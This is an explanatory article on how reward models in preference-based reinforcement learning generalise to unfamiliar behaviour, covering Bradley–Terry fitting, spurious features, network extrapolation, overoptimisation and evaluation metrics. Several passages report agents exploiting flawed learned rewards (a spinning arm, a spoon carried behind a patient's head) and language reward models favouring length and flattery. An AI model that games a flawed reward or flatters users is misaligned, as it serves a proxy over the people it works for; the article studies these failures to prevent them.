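# Out-of-distribution generalisation of reward models in preference-based reinforcement learning, and the use of synthetic queries to improve it

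## How does a reward model learn from comparisons of behaviour?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, using people's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from those judgements to score behaviour numerically, and the agent then learns to act in ways that score highly. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good performance but cannot easily define it with a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. The paper scaled the method up to deep neural networks, and most later work keeps its basic design.

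People judge only a small sample of what an agent does. The reward model has to generalise from that sample to score everything else, and its scores are often wrong for behaviour unlike anything in the sample. One proposed remedy is the synthetic query, a request to judge behaviour created by an optimiser or a generative model rather than behaviour the agent has produced in its environment.

### States, actions, policies and segments

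Reinforcement learning treats an agent's activity as a series of steps. The state is the situation at one step; for a simulated walking robot, it might be the position and speed of every joint. The agent responds with an action, such as a set of forces on the joints, and the environment moves to a new state. The environment's dynamics give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Each run begins in a state drawn from a distribution of starting states, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory.

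In standard reinforcement learning, the environment also gives the agent a reward after each step, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, often with later rewards discounted, and the agent's aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The preference-based version, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replaces the reward signal with a judge who answers questions and keeps everything else the same. Researchers usually assume that the answers reflect some true reward function, but the agent never observes it.

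The judge normally compares segments, which are short stretches of a trajectory. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. With very short clips, raters spent most of the time working out what was going on, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

### The training loop

The loop begins with the agent acting under a random policy. The earliest clips of a robot therefore mostly show it flailing, which gives a judge little basis for preferring one clip over another. *PEBBLE* (2021), a widely used method, addresses this by adding a preliminary phase in which the agent seeks out varied states before anyone judges its behaviour.

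Next, the system chooses pairs of segments from the recorded trajectories. It cannot use every pair, since 1,000 segments make 499,500 possible pairs. Methods therefore fix a budget of comparisons for each round, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) explains, and choose pairs either at random or with an acquisition function, which scores how useful each comparison would be. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

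The judge then watches both clips and picks one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them. The preference buffer stores all the comparisons except the declined ones. Hired raters in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per query on average, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

Supervised learning fits the reward model to the preference buffer. The policy then trains on the model's scores with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, as though those scores came from the environment. The method needs little human feedback because the model can score every step the agent takes, while people see less than 1% of them. As the model changes, the rewards stored with old experience become outdated, so *PEBBLE* recomputes them all at every update. The improved policy produces new trajectories, and the process repeats. In the 2017 system,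 these parts ran asynchronously.

### From answers to rewards

A comparison contains no number, so the fit needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward that the model gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of those rewards over a segment $\sigma$. The probability that the judge prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

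$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the predicted probability fits the answer:

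$$\text{loss}=-\big[\,y\ln P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)+(1-y)\ln P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\,\big].$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the judge chose segment 1, 0 if the judge chose segment 2, and 0.5 for a tie. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the preference buffer. Recent work such as *PrefMoE* (2026) uses almost the same formula and loss.

Suppose the rewards in segment 1 sum to 2.0 and those in segment 2 to 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers segment 1 is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 0.82. If the judge chooses segment 1, the loss is −ln 0.82, about 0.20. If the judge chooses segment 2, it is −ln 0.18, about 1.70. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the segment the judge did not choose, so the gradient is about four and a half times as large when the judge chooses segment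 2 as when the judge chooses segment 1.

The calculation uses only the difference between the two sums, so sums of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 0.82 and the same loss. How a sum is spread over the steps of a segment doesn't affect the result either, so one step worth 2.0 counts the same as twenty steps worth 0.1 each. Doubling every reward would double the difference and raise the probability to 0.95. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

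Some of this ambiguity remains however many comparisons are collected. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) observe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons cannot distinguish two reward functions that induce the same preferences over trajectories. This is harmless if both lead to the same policy. For example, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change which policy is best when all runs have the same length. But when the agent can affect how long a run lasts, a positive constant gives it an incentive to prolong the run, and a negative one gives it an incentive to finish early.

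The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the reward collected within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, using a pair of driving clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Summed reward is higher for the first clip, because the scrape lowers the second clip's total and the coming crash happens after the first clip ends, but most people would favour the second. Their alternative scores a clip by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. It predicted real people's choices better than summed reward did in a grid-world task. Regret is harder to compute because it requires estimating the best possible future from each state, and summed reward remains the usual choice.

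### Online and offline settings

The loop above is the online setting, where the agent keeps acting in its environment during training and the judge sees clips of its current behaviour. In the offline setting, the agent has a fixed dataset of recorded trajectories and no further access to the environment. The reward model learns from comparisons and then assigns a reward to every transition in the dataset (one step, made up of a state, an action and the state that follows). An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the dataset with these rewards. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes this as the standard method.

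The appeal of learning offline is safety. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of intensive care, where experimenting with treatments is unacceptable but clinicians can still say which course of treatment looks better. An offline learner cannot act in the environment, but it may still be able to query the judge. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ask the judge new questions about recorded segments. Pace and colleagues instead ask about trajectories simulated with a learned dynamics model, a network trained on the recorded transitions to predict what follows from each action. Synthetic queries are therefore possible offline as well as online.

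Older papers use "offline" differently. For Christiano and colleagues, "offline" training of the reward model means that all the questions came at the start, but the agent kept acting in its environment.

### Behaviour outside the preference buffer

Out-of-distribution behaviour is behaviour that is rare or absent in a given dataset. For a reward model, that dataset is the preference buffer, which is small. The 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for each simulated robot contain at most 1,400 clips, or between 23 and 47 minutes of footage. An agent's full record of experience is far larger and can contain many examples of a behaviour that no judge ever saw. Such behaviour is in distribution for a policy or dynamics model trained on the full record, but out of distribution for the reward model. Coverage is how well a dataset represents the behaviour on which a model will have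 to work.

A reward model can encounter unfamiliar behaviour even in an unchanged environment, because each round of training in the loop changes what the agent does. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tests a more abrupt change by freezing a finished reward model and using it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent starts out clumsy, and a buffer full of competent behaviour may contain little information about clumsy behaviour.

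A change in the starting states leaves the dynamics and the true reward the same, but runs begin in states where training runs seldom or never began. For example, a driving agent that always started on the road in training may have to start on the verge. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) define their test environment this way in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*.

The dynamics or the task can change too. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) tests a case where ten of fifteen measured features follow a new distribution in the target domain and the other five keep their old one. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) adds a second goal to a small grid world, though its reward models learned from true reward values rather than comparisons. The old judgements are still relevant when the task changes in this sense.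 But if the person now wants something else, the old answers are evidence about the wrong objective, and better generalisation cannot fix that.

These shifts rarely occur alone. An agent that starts somewhere new or moves under new dynamics will usually also behave differently, so a single transfer score can reflect the effects of several shifts.

### Synthetic queries, labels and experience

"Synthetic" describes three things in this literature, and a result about one of them is not evidence about the others.

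A synthetic query shows the user artificial behaviour, and it need not be a comparison. For example, Reddy and colleagues use a generative model to build a trajectory from scratch, then ask a user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.

A synthetic label is an answer from a program or a model instead of a person, and the behaviour it refers to may be real. *PrefCLM* (2024) gets these labels from a group of large language models, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* gets them from a vision-language model given segments recorded from a simulated robot arm. A query and its label can both be synthetic, as in the experiments of Reddy and colleagues, where simulated users did the labelling.

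Synthetic experience consists of generated transitions that train the policy directly. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes agents that learn largely from trajectories generated by a learned dynamics model. In *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models* (2026), a learned estimate of future reward is used to select promising actions, and the resulting transitions are added directly to the policy's training data. No one judges these transitions, so they add no information about what people want. However, generated behaviour can be both judged by people and used to train the policy. In *Ctrl-World* (2025), people judge whether generated robot trajectories succeed, and the successful ones are then used to improve the policy.

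The papers' own wording is a poor guide, as the following phrases show.

| Source | Phrase | What it refers to | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | "synthetic queries" | A program's answers about recorded segments | Synthetic labels |
| Knox and colleagues | "synthetic preferences" | Answers computed from a known reward | Synthetic labels |
| McKinney and colleagues | "synthetic data" | Answers sampled from the Bradley–Terry formula | Synthetic labels |
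| Kaufmann and colleagues | "synthesize queries" | Forming queries from stored trajectories | Real queries |
| Reddy and colleagues | "synthetic trajectories" | Behaviour built by an optimiser for a user to judge | Synthetic queries |

### Simulated teachers

Most synthetic labels in this field come from simulated teachers, programs that have access to the true reward of a benchmark task and use it to answer queries. The learner receives only the answers. Simulated teachers are fast and cheap, and they let the experimenter score the trained agent by its true return, which is the sum of the true rewards it receives.

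The simplest teacher always prefers the segment with the larger sum of true rewards. People are less reliable, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a benchmark with several flawed teachers. One answers at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a short-sighted one puts more weight on the end of the segment. Others skip a pair when neither segment earns enough reward, or declare a tie when the sums are close. The two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with the teachers whose labels were correct, but often did poorly with those that could give wrong labels.

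How well human answers work compared with a program's varies by task. On the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on one four-legged robot, where they did better. This was apparently because the raters had instructions to favour an upright posture. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score over seven datasets of 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with people. The gap was larger on one of the walking datasets, where the score was 108.1 with the scripted teacher and 90.8 with people.

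## Why does a reward model fail on behaviour unlike its training segments?

A reward model can agree with the judge on nearly every comparison in the preference buffer, and on new comparisons of the same kind, yet still give high scores to behaviour the judge would reject. One cause is that the comparisons may leave part of the reward undetermined, so that many reward functions fit them equally well. The network's architecture and starting weights also largely determine the scores it gives to unfamiliar behaviour. Features that rose and fell together in training can vary separately in new behaviour. Finally, training a policy on the scores shifts the agent towards behaviour whose scores are too high. More comparisons help with only some of these problems.

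### Comparisons that leave a weight undetermined

Suppose that the true reward for a stretch of driving depends on two features, the progress $p$ along the route and the time $o$ spent off the road. The true weights are (1, −4), so a segment is worth $p-4o$. Every segment in the preference buffer comes from driving on the road, where $o=0$. A linear reward model with weights $w_p$ and $w_o$ bases its prediction for a pair of segments on the gap

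$$\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2)=w_p(p_1-p_2)+w_o(o_1-o_2)=w_p(p_1-p_2).$$

The off-road weight $w_o$ doesn't affect the predictions or the loss for these comparisons, so they never change it. If it starts at zero, or if training penalises large weights, the learned weights are (1, 0). If it started at 2 with no penalty, it would stay at 2, and the model would reward leaving the road.

Suppose the agent finds a short cut across a field, with $p=5$ and $o=3$, and a safe alternative has $p=4$ and $o=0$. The learned rewards are 5 and 4, so the model gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1), or 0.73, that the judge prefers the short cut. The true returns are −7 and 4, for which the same formula gives a probability of about one in 60,000. Testing the model on more on-road segments would not reveal this error.

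One judged comparison between these two segments would change the off-road weight $w_o$. The judge picks the safe one, and the loss on that answer is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The difference in predicted return is $1+3w_o$, so training lowers $w_o$ until the answer becomes likely. If the judge makes no mistakes, the answer implies only that $w_o$ is below −1/3. Better-chosen pairs give a narrower range. If $w_p$ is known to be 1, comparing ($p=5$, $o=1$) with ($p=2$, $o=0$) shows that $w_o$ is below −3, and comparing the same off-road segment with ($p=0$, $o=0$) shows that it is above −5. Comparing two segments that both have $o=3$ would not help determine $w_o$, because the off-road terms cancel, so the buffer needs pairs that differ in $o$, which off-road footage alone does not guarantee.

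Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited data can leave the reward of some transitions undetermined. If the comparisons include every possible stretch of behaviour, and the errors in the answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, they determine the reward of every transition that the environment allows. If they include only whole runs from the usual starting states, transitions that no run can reach may have any reward. A change of dynamics can make previously impossible transitions possible, and even the fuller set of comparisons does not determine their reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that when the new environment has very different reachable states, the learned reward mostly reflects the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to favour some functions over others.

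These theorems rely on Knox and colleagues' definition of when preferences identify a reward function, which assumes a dataset that is both infinite and exhaustive. A buffer that contains only on-road driving will never be exhaustive, however large it grows.

### How networks extrapolate

Most reward models are neural networks, and many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces. According to *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), its predictions become linear along any direction from the origin almost as soon as the inputs leave the range of the training data. The paper proves this for two-layer networks. The network can therefore match the true function outside the data only if that function is nearly linear in those directions.

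Many rewards peak at one point and fall on both sides of it. Let $x$ be a robot hand's signed distance from its target, negative before the target and positive beyond it, with a true reward of $-|x|$. If nearly all the training segments stop short of the target, the function $x$ fits them almost as well as $-|x|$ does. A network that continues this slope past the target predicts a reward of 3 for an overshoot of 3, when the true reward is −3. The network would also be confident in this error, giving a Bradley–Terry probability of 0.95 that the judge prefers an overshoot of 3 to a perfect stop, and above 0.9999 for an overshoot of 10.

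*Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites a general result that ReLU networks give arbitrarily confident predictions far from their data. It also tested networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and these diverged on both sides even though a single GELU unit levels off on one side. It notes, however, that ReLU networks learn linear functions correctly when the training data are diverse enough. If off-road time lowers the true reward by a fixed amount per second, a modest range of off-road segments could be enough for the model to judge longer excursions correctly.

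### Features that vary together

Off-road time never varied in the example above. Even when a feature does vary, a reward model can't separate it from the one that matters if the two always change together. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up the larger of two boxes. In every training comparison the large box is red and the small one blue, so a model that rewards redness makes no mistakes on those comparisons but fails when the large box is blue.

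The scale of a feature can affect how much the model relies on it. Suppose that size and colour each differ by 1 in every training pair. Only the sum of their weights affects the predictions on these pairs, and a linear model trained by gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally. After the colours swap, the two contributions cancel and the model rates the two boxes equally. If the colour code instead differs by 2 while size still differs by 1, the colour weight grows twice as fast. With weights $t$ and $2t$, the reward gap after the swap is $t-4t=-3t$, so the model picks the wrong box.

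Hwang and colleagues tested this with cubes in a simulator, using labels from a program. One model received positions, sizes and colours as numbers. After training on picking comparisons, it was right on 98% of new pairs with the usual colours and 54% with the colours swapped. For models that received camera images instead, swapping the colours reduced accuracy from 83% to 17% for picking and from 100% to 5% for pulling. Scores so far below chance mean that colour was determining the models' choices.

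Training one model on four tasks at once raised accuracy on image-based pulling with swapped colours from 5% to 59%, because the larger cube was red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two. Adding a stated reason to each comparison ("the cube is larger") and training the model to explain the choice through that reason raised accuracy to 98%.

In these experiments, the correlation within each task was perfect. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse imperfect correlations in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the linear case they analyse, this amounts to the same logistic regression on feature differences. They call a feature spurious if it is associated with the preferred option in training but has no effect on its quality. Such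 a feature can gain weight because it is more common among preferred options, or because it correlates with a feature that does affect quality and receives part of that feature's weight. In general, the weight persists even with unlimited data from the training distribution.

The exception is when the answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the reward is linear in the features that matter, and the features are not perfectly correlated. The two contributions then cancel and the spurious weight goes to zero. Real data will rarely meet these conditions. For example, the model's inputs may leave out something that people care about, and the model then puts weight on a correlated feature instead.

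### Causal confusion in robot tasks

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) was the first systematic study of these failures in preference-based reward learning. Causal confusion means that the model rewards things that merely accompany good behaviour. The study's three main tasks are Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target; Feeding, in which a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth; and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

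To get varied behaviour, the researchers took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They paired every trajectory with every other in sets of 40, 120 and 324, which gave datasets of 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. A simulated teacher labelled each pair using the true reward, and made no mistakes in the main experiments. The reward model's inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward, plus distractor features that have no effect on it. In Reacher, eight of the thirteen inputs were distractors, including the speeds of the two joints. The researchers then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps and compared it with a policy trained on the true reward. The results below are for the largest dataset.

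| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | True return: policy from learned reward | True return: policy from true reward | Success: learned reward | Success: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |

Weak policy training cannot explain the gap, because the reward model scored the bad policy above the good one in all three tasks (45.0 to 3.4 in Reacher).

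In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data, and the spinning arm moved far faster than any arm in that data. The model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but ranked a folded, spinning arm above both. In Feeding, most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth. The robot therefore carried the spoon past the face and behind the patient's head, like the overshooting hand in the earlier example. In Itch Scratching, the model put too much weight on the movement of two joints, so the robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch.

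Larger datasets had mixed effects. Success in Feeding rose from 6% to 44% to 60% across the three sizes, but success in Itch Scratching stayed near zero. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 93.9% with the smallest dataset to 96.6% with the largest, while the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The 52,326 comparisons came from only 324 trajectories, so the data were less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. More data produced a well-aligned reward model for HalfCheetah, a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

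Several changes reduced the failure, but each depends on someone knowing which features matter. Removing distractors from Reacher's inputs improved the policy almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was the distance from spoon to mouth, which does affect the true reward. In Itch Scratching, a bigger network and more data did not help, but performance rose sharply when the model received an input indicating whether a proper scratch had occurred. In a version of Feeding where the learned reward led to 97% success, hiding the features that tracked the food cut success to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way.

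Two other attempts failed. Penalising the policy for behaviour that a classifier could distinguish from the training data made things worse, because the policy exploited the classifier's errors too. The researchers also tried adding comparisons involving ten trajectories from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds, but the policy remained poor. They describe this trial as preliminary, but it is a reason for caution about generalising from the off-road example. One comparison can begin to correct a single weight in a linear model, but a network may overrate many behaviours, and when one is corrected the policy may settle on another.

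The study did not test human judges, but it included a teacher that sampled its labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which made fewer than 3% of them wrong. With this teacher, test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse, so the results with perfect labels may understate the problem when people judge.

### Shortcuts in language reward models

Reward models for language models learn to score written answers from people's comparisons of them. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats these models' reliance on length, an agreeable tone and flattery as a single problem, shortcut learning. The mechanism is the same as with the coloured cubes. If the chosen answers in the training data tend to be longer, length is an easy way to predict the choice, but it stops working when a long answer is bad.

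Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness affect reward models' choices. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Four reward models then chose between the plain and exaggerated versions, and people judged 100 pairs for each feature. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The training data leaned the same way as the models, but more mildly. When only one of two answers used list formatting, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon.

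The evidence is weaker for some of the five features than for others. The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, but on only about 15% for list formatting, which people also liked. The models scored flattering answers higher about as often as people preferred them. If a model reproduces a real human weakness for flattery, the problem is in its labels.

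Suppressing a shortcut does not by itself teach the model what makes an answer good. Ye and colleagues trained a reward model while penalising correlation between its scores and several shortcut features. On a benchmark with subtle differences in style and content, the correlations of its scores with length, tone and flattery fell to nearly zero. Yet its accuracy on the hardest comparisons was 46.9%, compared with 46.6% for an established reward model of the same size trained on other data.

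### How training the policy amplifies errors

An overrated behaviour does little harm while the agent rarely produces it. Training the policy changes how often it appears. A common way to limit this is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy. The best policy under such a penalty has a simple form, which Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, take as their starting point:

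$$\pi_\beta(x)\propto e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

Here $x$ is a behaviour, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is its probability under the reference policy and $\hat r(x)$ is its learned reward. The temperature $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a lower $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy in the driving example takes the short cut in 1% of runs and the safe route in the rest. The learned reward is 5 for the short cut and 4 for the safe route, so optimisation multiplies the odds of the short cut by $e^{1/\beta}$.

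| Temperature | Runs that take the short cut | Average learned reward | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1% | 4.01 | 3.89 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 4.03 | 3.71 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 4.60 | −2.60 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 5.00 | −6.95 |

The learned reward rises at every step while the true return collapses. If the formula had used the true reward, the short cut would have nearly disappeared at a temperature of 1.

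The same thing happens when a model's scores are too low as often as they are too high. A behaviour's score is its true reward plus an error, so the highest-scoring behaviours are disproportionately those with large positive errors. Tien and colleagues saw the effect when they compared a larger and a smaller network. By one measure of distance between reward functions, the larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the trained policies' behaviour (0.707 against 0.598).

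An online system is also more likely to correct a reward that is too high than one that is too low. The agent produces overrated behaviour more often, so the system may show it to the judge, but the agent drops underrated behaviour, which the judge may then never see. Correction depends on continuing to query the judge during training, and Christiano and colleagues found that asking all the questions at the start could lead to bizarre behaviour.

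Higuchi and colleagues study which features a network learns under these conditions. In their mathematical model, the true reward depends on the input through a single hidden direction, and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. The network first learns that direction, then how the reward varies along it. In the first stage, training gives high-reward samples exponentially more weight. They prove that a constant fraction of the network's units learn the direction if the temperature stays above a threshold that does not grow with the number of inputs. Too low a temperature at this stage could let a few misleading high-reward samples dominate. Afterwards, lowering the temperature makes the policy favour high-reward outputs more strongly but also magnifies the remaining errors, so only a certain range of temperatures works well. This range is narrower when the weights come from an imperfect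 learned reward.

This analysis covers a favourable case. The network trains on noisy reward values, which carry more information than comparisons, and the inputs vary in every direction, so no feature stays constant in training the way off-road time does. Errors still grow under optimisation, so training the policy requires caution even when the data are good.

### What more comparisons can fix

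More comparisons of the same kind reduce ordinary estimation error, which comes from having a limited number of noisy answers. If progress differs by 1 in every pair of the on-road buffer, the standard error of the progress weight is about $1/\sqrt{n\times0.73\times0.27}$ for $n$ comparisons, which is 0.23 for 100 comparisons and 0.023 for 10,000. But the off-road weight is as uncertain after 10,000 comparisons as it was before the first. Moya and colleagues similarly find in their theory that part of the error after a shift shrinks as the dataset grows, while the part that comes from the spurious weights does not.

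Hwang and colleagues checked this by varying the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000. With the colours swapped, the accuracy of a model trained on comparisons alone rose from 57% to 69% at picking and from 67% to 77% at placing. Adding reasons to the comparisons gave the model a way to tell size from colour, and its accuracy at picking then rose from 73% to 91%, a larger gain from the same extra data.

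The on-road buffer lacks coverage. For a reward model, good coverage means that the comparisons include pairs that differ in each feature that will matter later, and pairs in which features that usually favour the same segment favour different ones. Theorists quantify this with coverage coefficients. The amount of coverage needed depends on the shape of the reward. Learning a linear penalty for off-road time takes only a few pairs that differ in off-road time, while learning a reward that peaks at a target takes segments on both sides of the peak.

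Ties, which are pairs of answers that the judge would rate equally good but that differ in a spurious feature, can also supply coverage. Moya and colleagues propose adding them to the training data. The loss on a tie is lowest when both answers get the same score, so training on ties pushes the weight on the spurious feature towards zero without changing the other weights. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes a test in which a small language model learned to choose hotels for a user from data in which ratings correlated with street numbers. The model did badly when that correlation disappeared or reversed, but did much better when its training included ties.

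*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers the same. Choosing the ties with the largest score gap achieved a comparable reduction with fewer ties than choosing at random. However, the method builds each tie by changing the spurious feature of an existing answer, so someone has to know which feature to change. Off-road time is always zero in the on-road buffer, so someone looking only at the data would have no reason to test it.

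## How is a reward model's performance on new behaviour measured?

Researchers evaluate a reward model by checking its scores directly or by training a policy on them and observing its behaviour. Checking scores takes much less computation, and any error clearly belongs to the reward model, but the result depends on which behaviour the tester chose to check. Training a policy can expose errors in behaviour the tester did not choose, but a bad result may come from the policy learner rather than the reward model.

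### Agreement with held-out judgements

Pairwise accuracy is the share of judged pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the segment that the judge chose. To test generalisation, the pairs must show the new behaviour. For example, a reward model for driving that was trained on road footage would be tested on pairs that include segments of the car driving onto the grass. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that accuracy is popular largely because it requires only judgements, not access to the true reward.

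Unreliable judges limit the accuracy any model can reach. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large reward model in place of human judges and sampled its answers from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Of the 300,000 sampled labels, 33.6% differed from the noise-free labels, so a perfect reward model would have agreed with only 66.4% of them.

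A reward model can also have high accuracy and still make the errors that matter most. For example, a model might score the ten worst of 1,000 behaviours, all with different true returns, above the other 990, but order the behaviours correctly within each group. It would get 10 × 990 = 9,900 of the 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 98.0%. An optimiser that picks the highest-scoring behaviour would still pick one of the ten worst.

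A random test of 100 pairs would contain about two errors, which could easily be mistaken for noise. Asking a judge about the ten highest-scoring behaviours would expose the problem. Some recent work on language models focuses on the top of the ranking. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies how well score ranks match true usefulness within a fixed pool of candidate answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares whole distributions of rewards, because comparing averages misses discrepancies among high-reward answers.

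The likelihood of the true labels, which is the probability the model gives to the correct answers, also reflects the model's confidence. Papers usually report its average logarithm, which is the cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed. Suppose two models each get 98 of 100 pairs right. One always gives its choice a probability of 0.98, for an average loss of 0.098. The other always gives 0.9999, and its average loss is 0.184 because each of its two errors has a loss of 9.2. Like accuracy, likelihood is an average over judged pairs, so it can dilute a few disastrous errors. It also changes when all the rewards double, although the best policy stays the same.

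### Detecting unsafe states

When the concern is safety, the tester can turn the reward model into a classifier that flags any state with a predicted reward below a threshold. The detection rate is the share of unsafe states that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe states that it flags. Calculating them requires a set of states whose safety is known. Neither rate means much alone, since a classifier that flags every state has a perfect detection rate but a false positive rate of 100%.

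Suppose the ten worst of the 1,000 behaviours in the example are unsafe, and the classifier flags the ten with the lowest scores. Its detection rate is zero and its false positive rate is 10/990, or about 1%, yet 98% of its classifications are correct. The two rates reveal a failure that overall accuracy obscures. However, both depend on which unsafe states are in the test set, and neither measures how often a trained policy would reach the unsafe states that the classifier misses.

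### Why low error does not guarantee low regret

The regret of a policy is the gap between its true return and the best achievable true return. Dividing this by the gap between the best and worst achievable true returns gives a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (as bad as possible). *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) examines when a low average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. It measures the error as the average difference between learned and true rewards over a data distribution $D$ of states and actions, divided by the range of the true reward.

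One of their results is that if $D$ gives every possible pair of state and action some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. However, the error has to shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest pair, which may be tiny in any realistic environment.

The other result shows that a reward function with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ can make a bad policy optimal. Such a function exists if a policy has regret of at least $L$ and the state-action pairs it visits have a total probability below $\varepsilon$ under $D$. The function equals the true reward everywhere except on those pairs, where it gives the maximum reward. The bad policy then earns the maximum at every step, so no other policy can beat it. The average error stays below $\varepsilon$ because $D$ rarely includes the altered pairs.

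If off-road driving makes up 0.1% of the data, a reward model can have an average error of 0.1% and still give its highest reward to a policy that never uses the road. Broader data cannot always prevent this. If 1,000 bad policies visit entirely different states, then under any data distribution, the states visited by at least one of them have a total probability of no more than a thousandth. Fluri and colleagues find similar problems when a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy. The theorem shows that a low error is not enough to rule out the harmful reward function, but it does not imply that training will produce it.

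### Correlation with true return

Another test measures the correlation between total learned reward and true return across a set of trajectories. It requires the true reward, and it can miss rare errors because it averages over the chosen trajectories. In the example of 1,000 behaviours, the rank correlation is 0.94.

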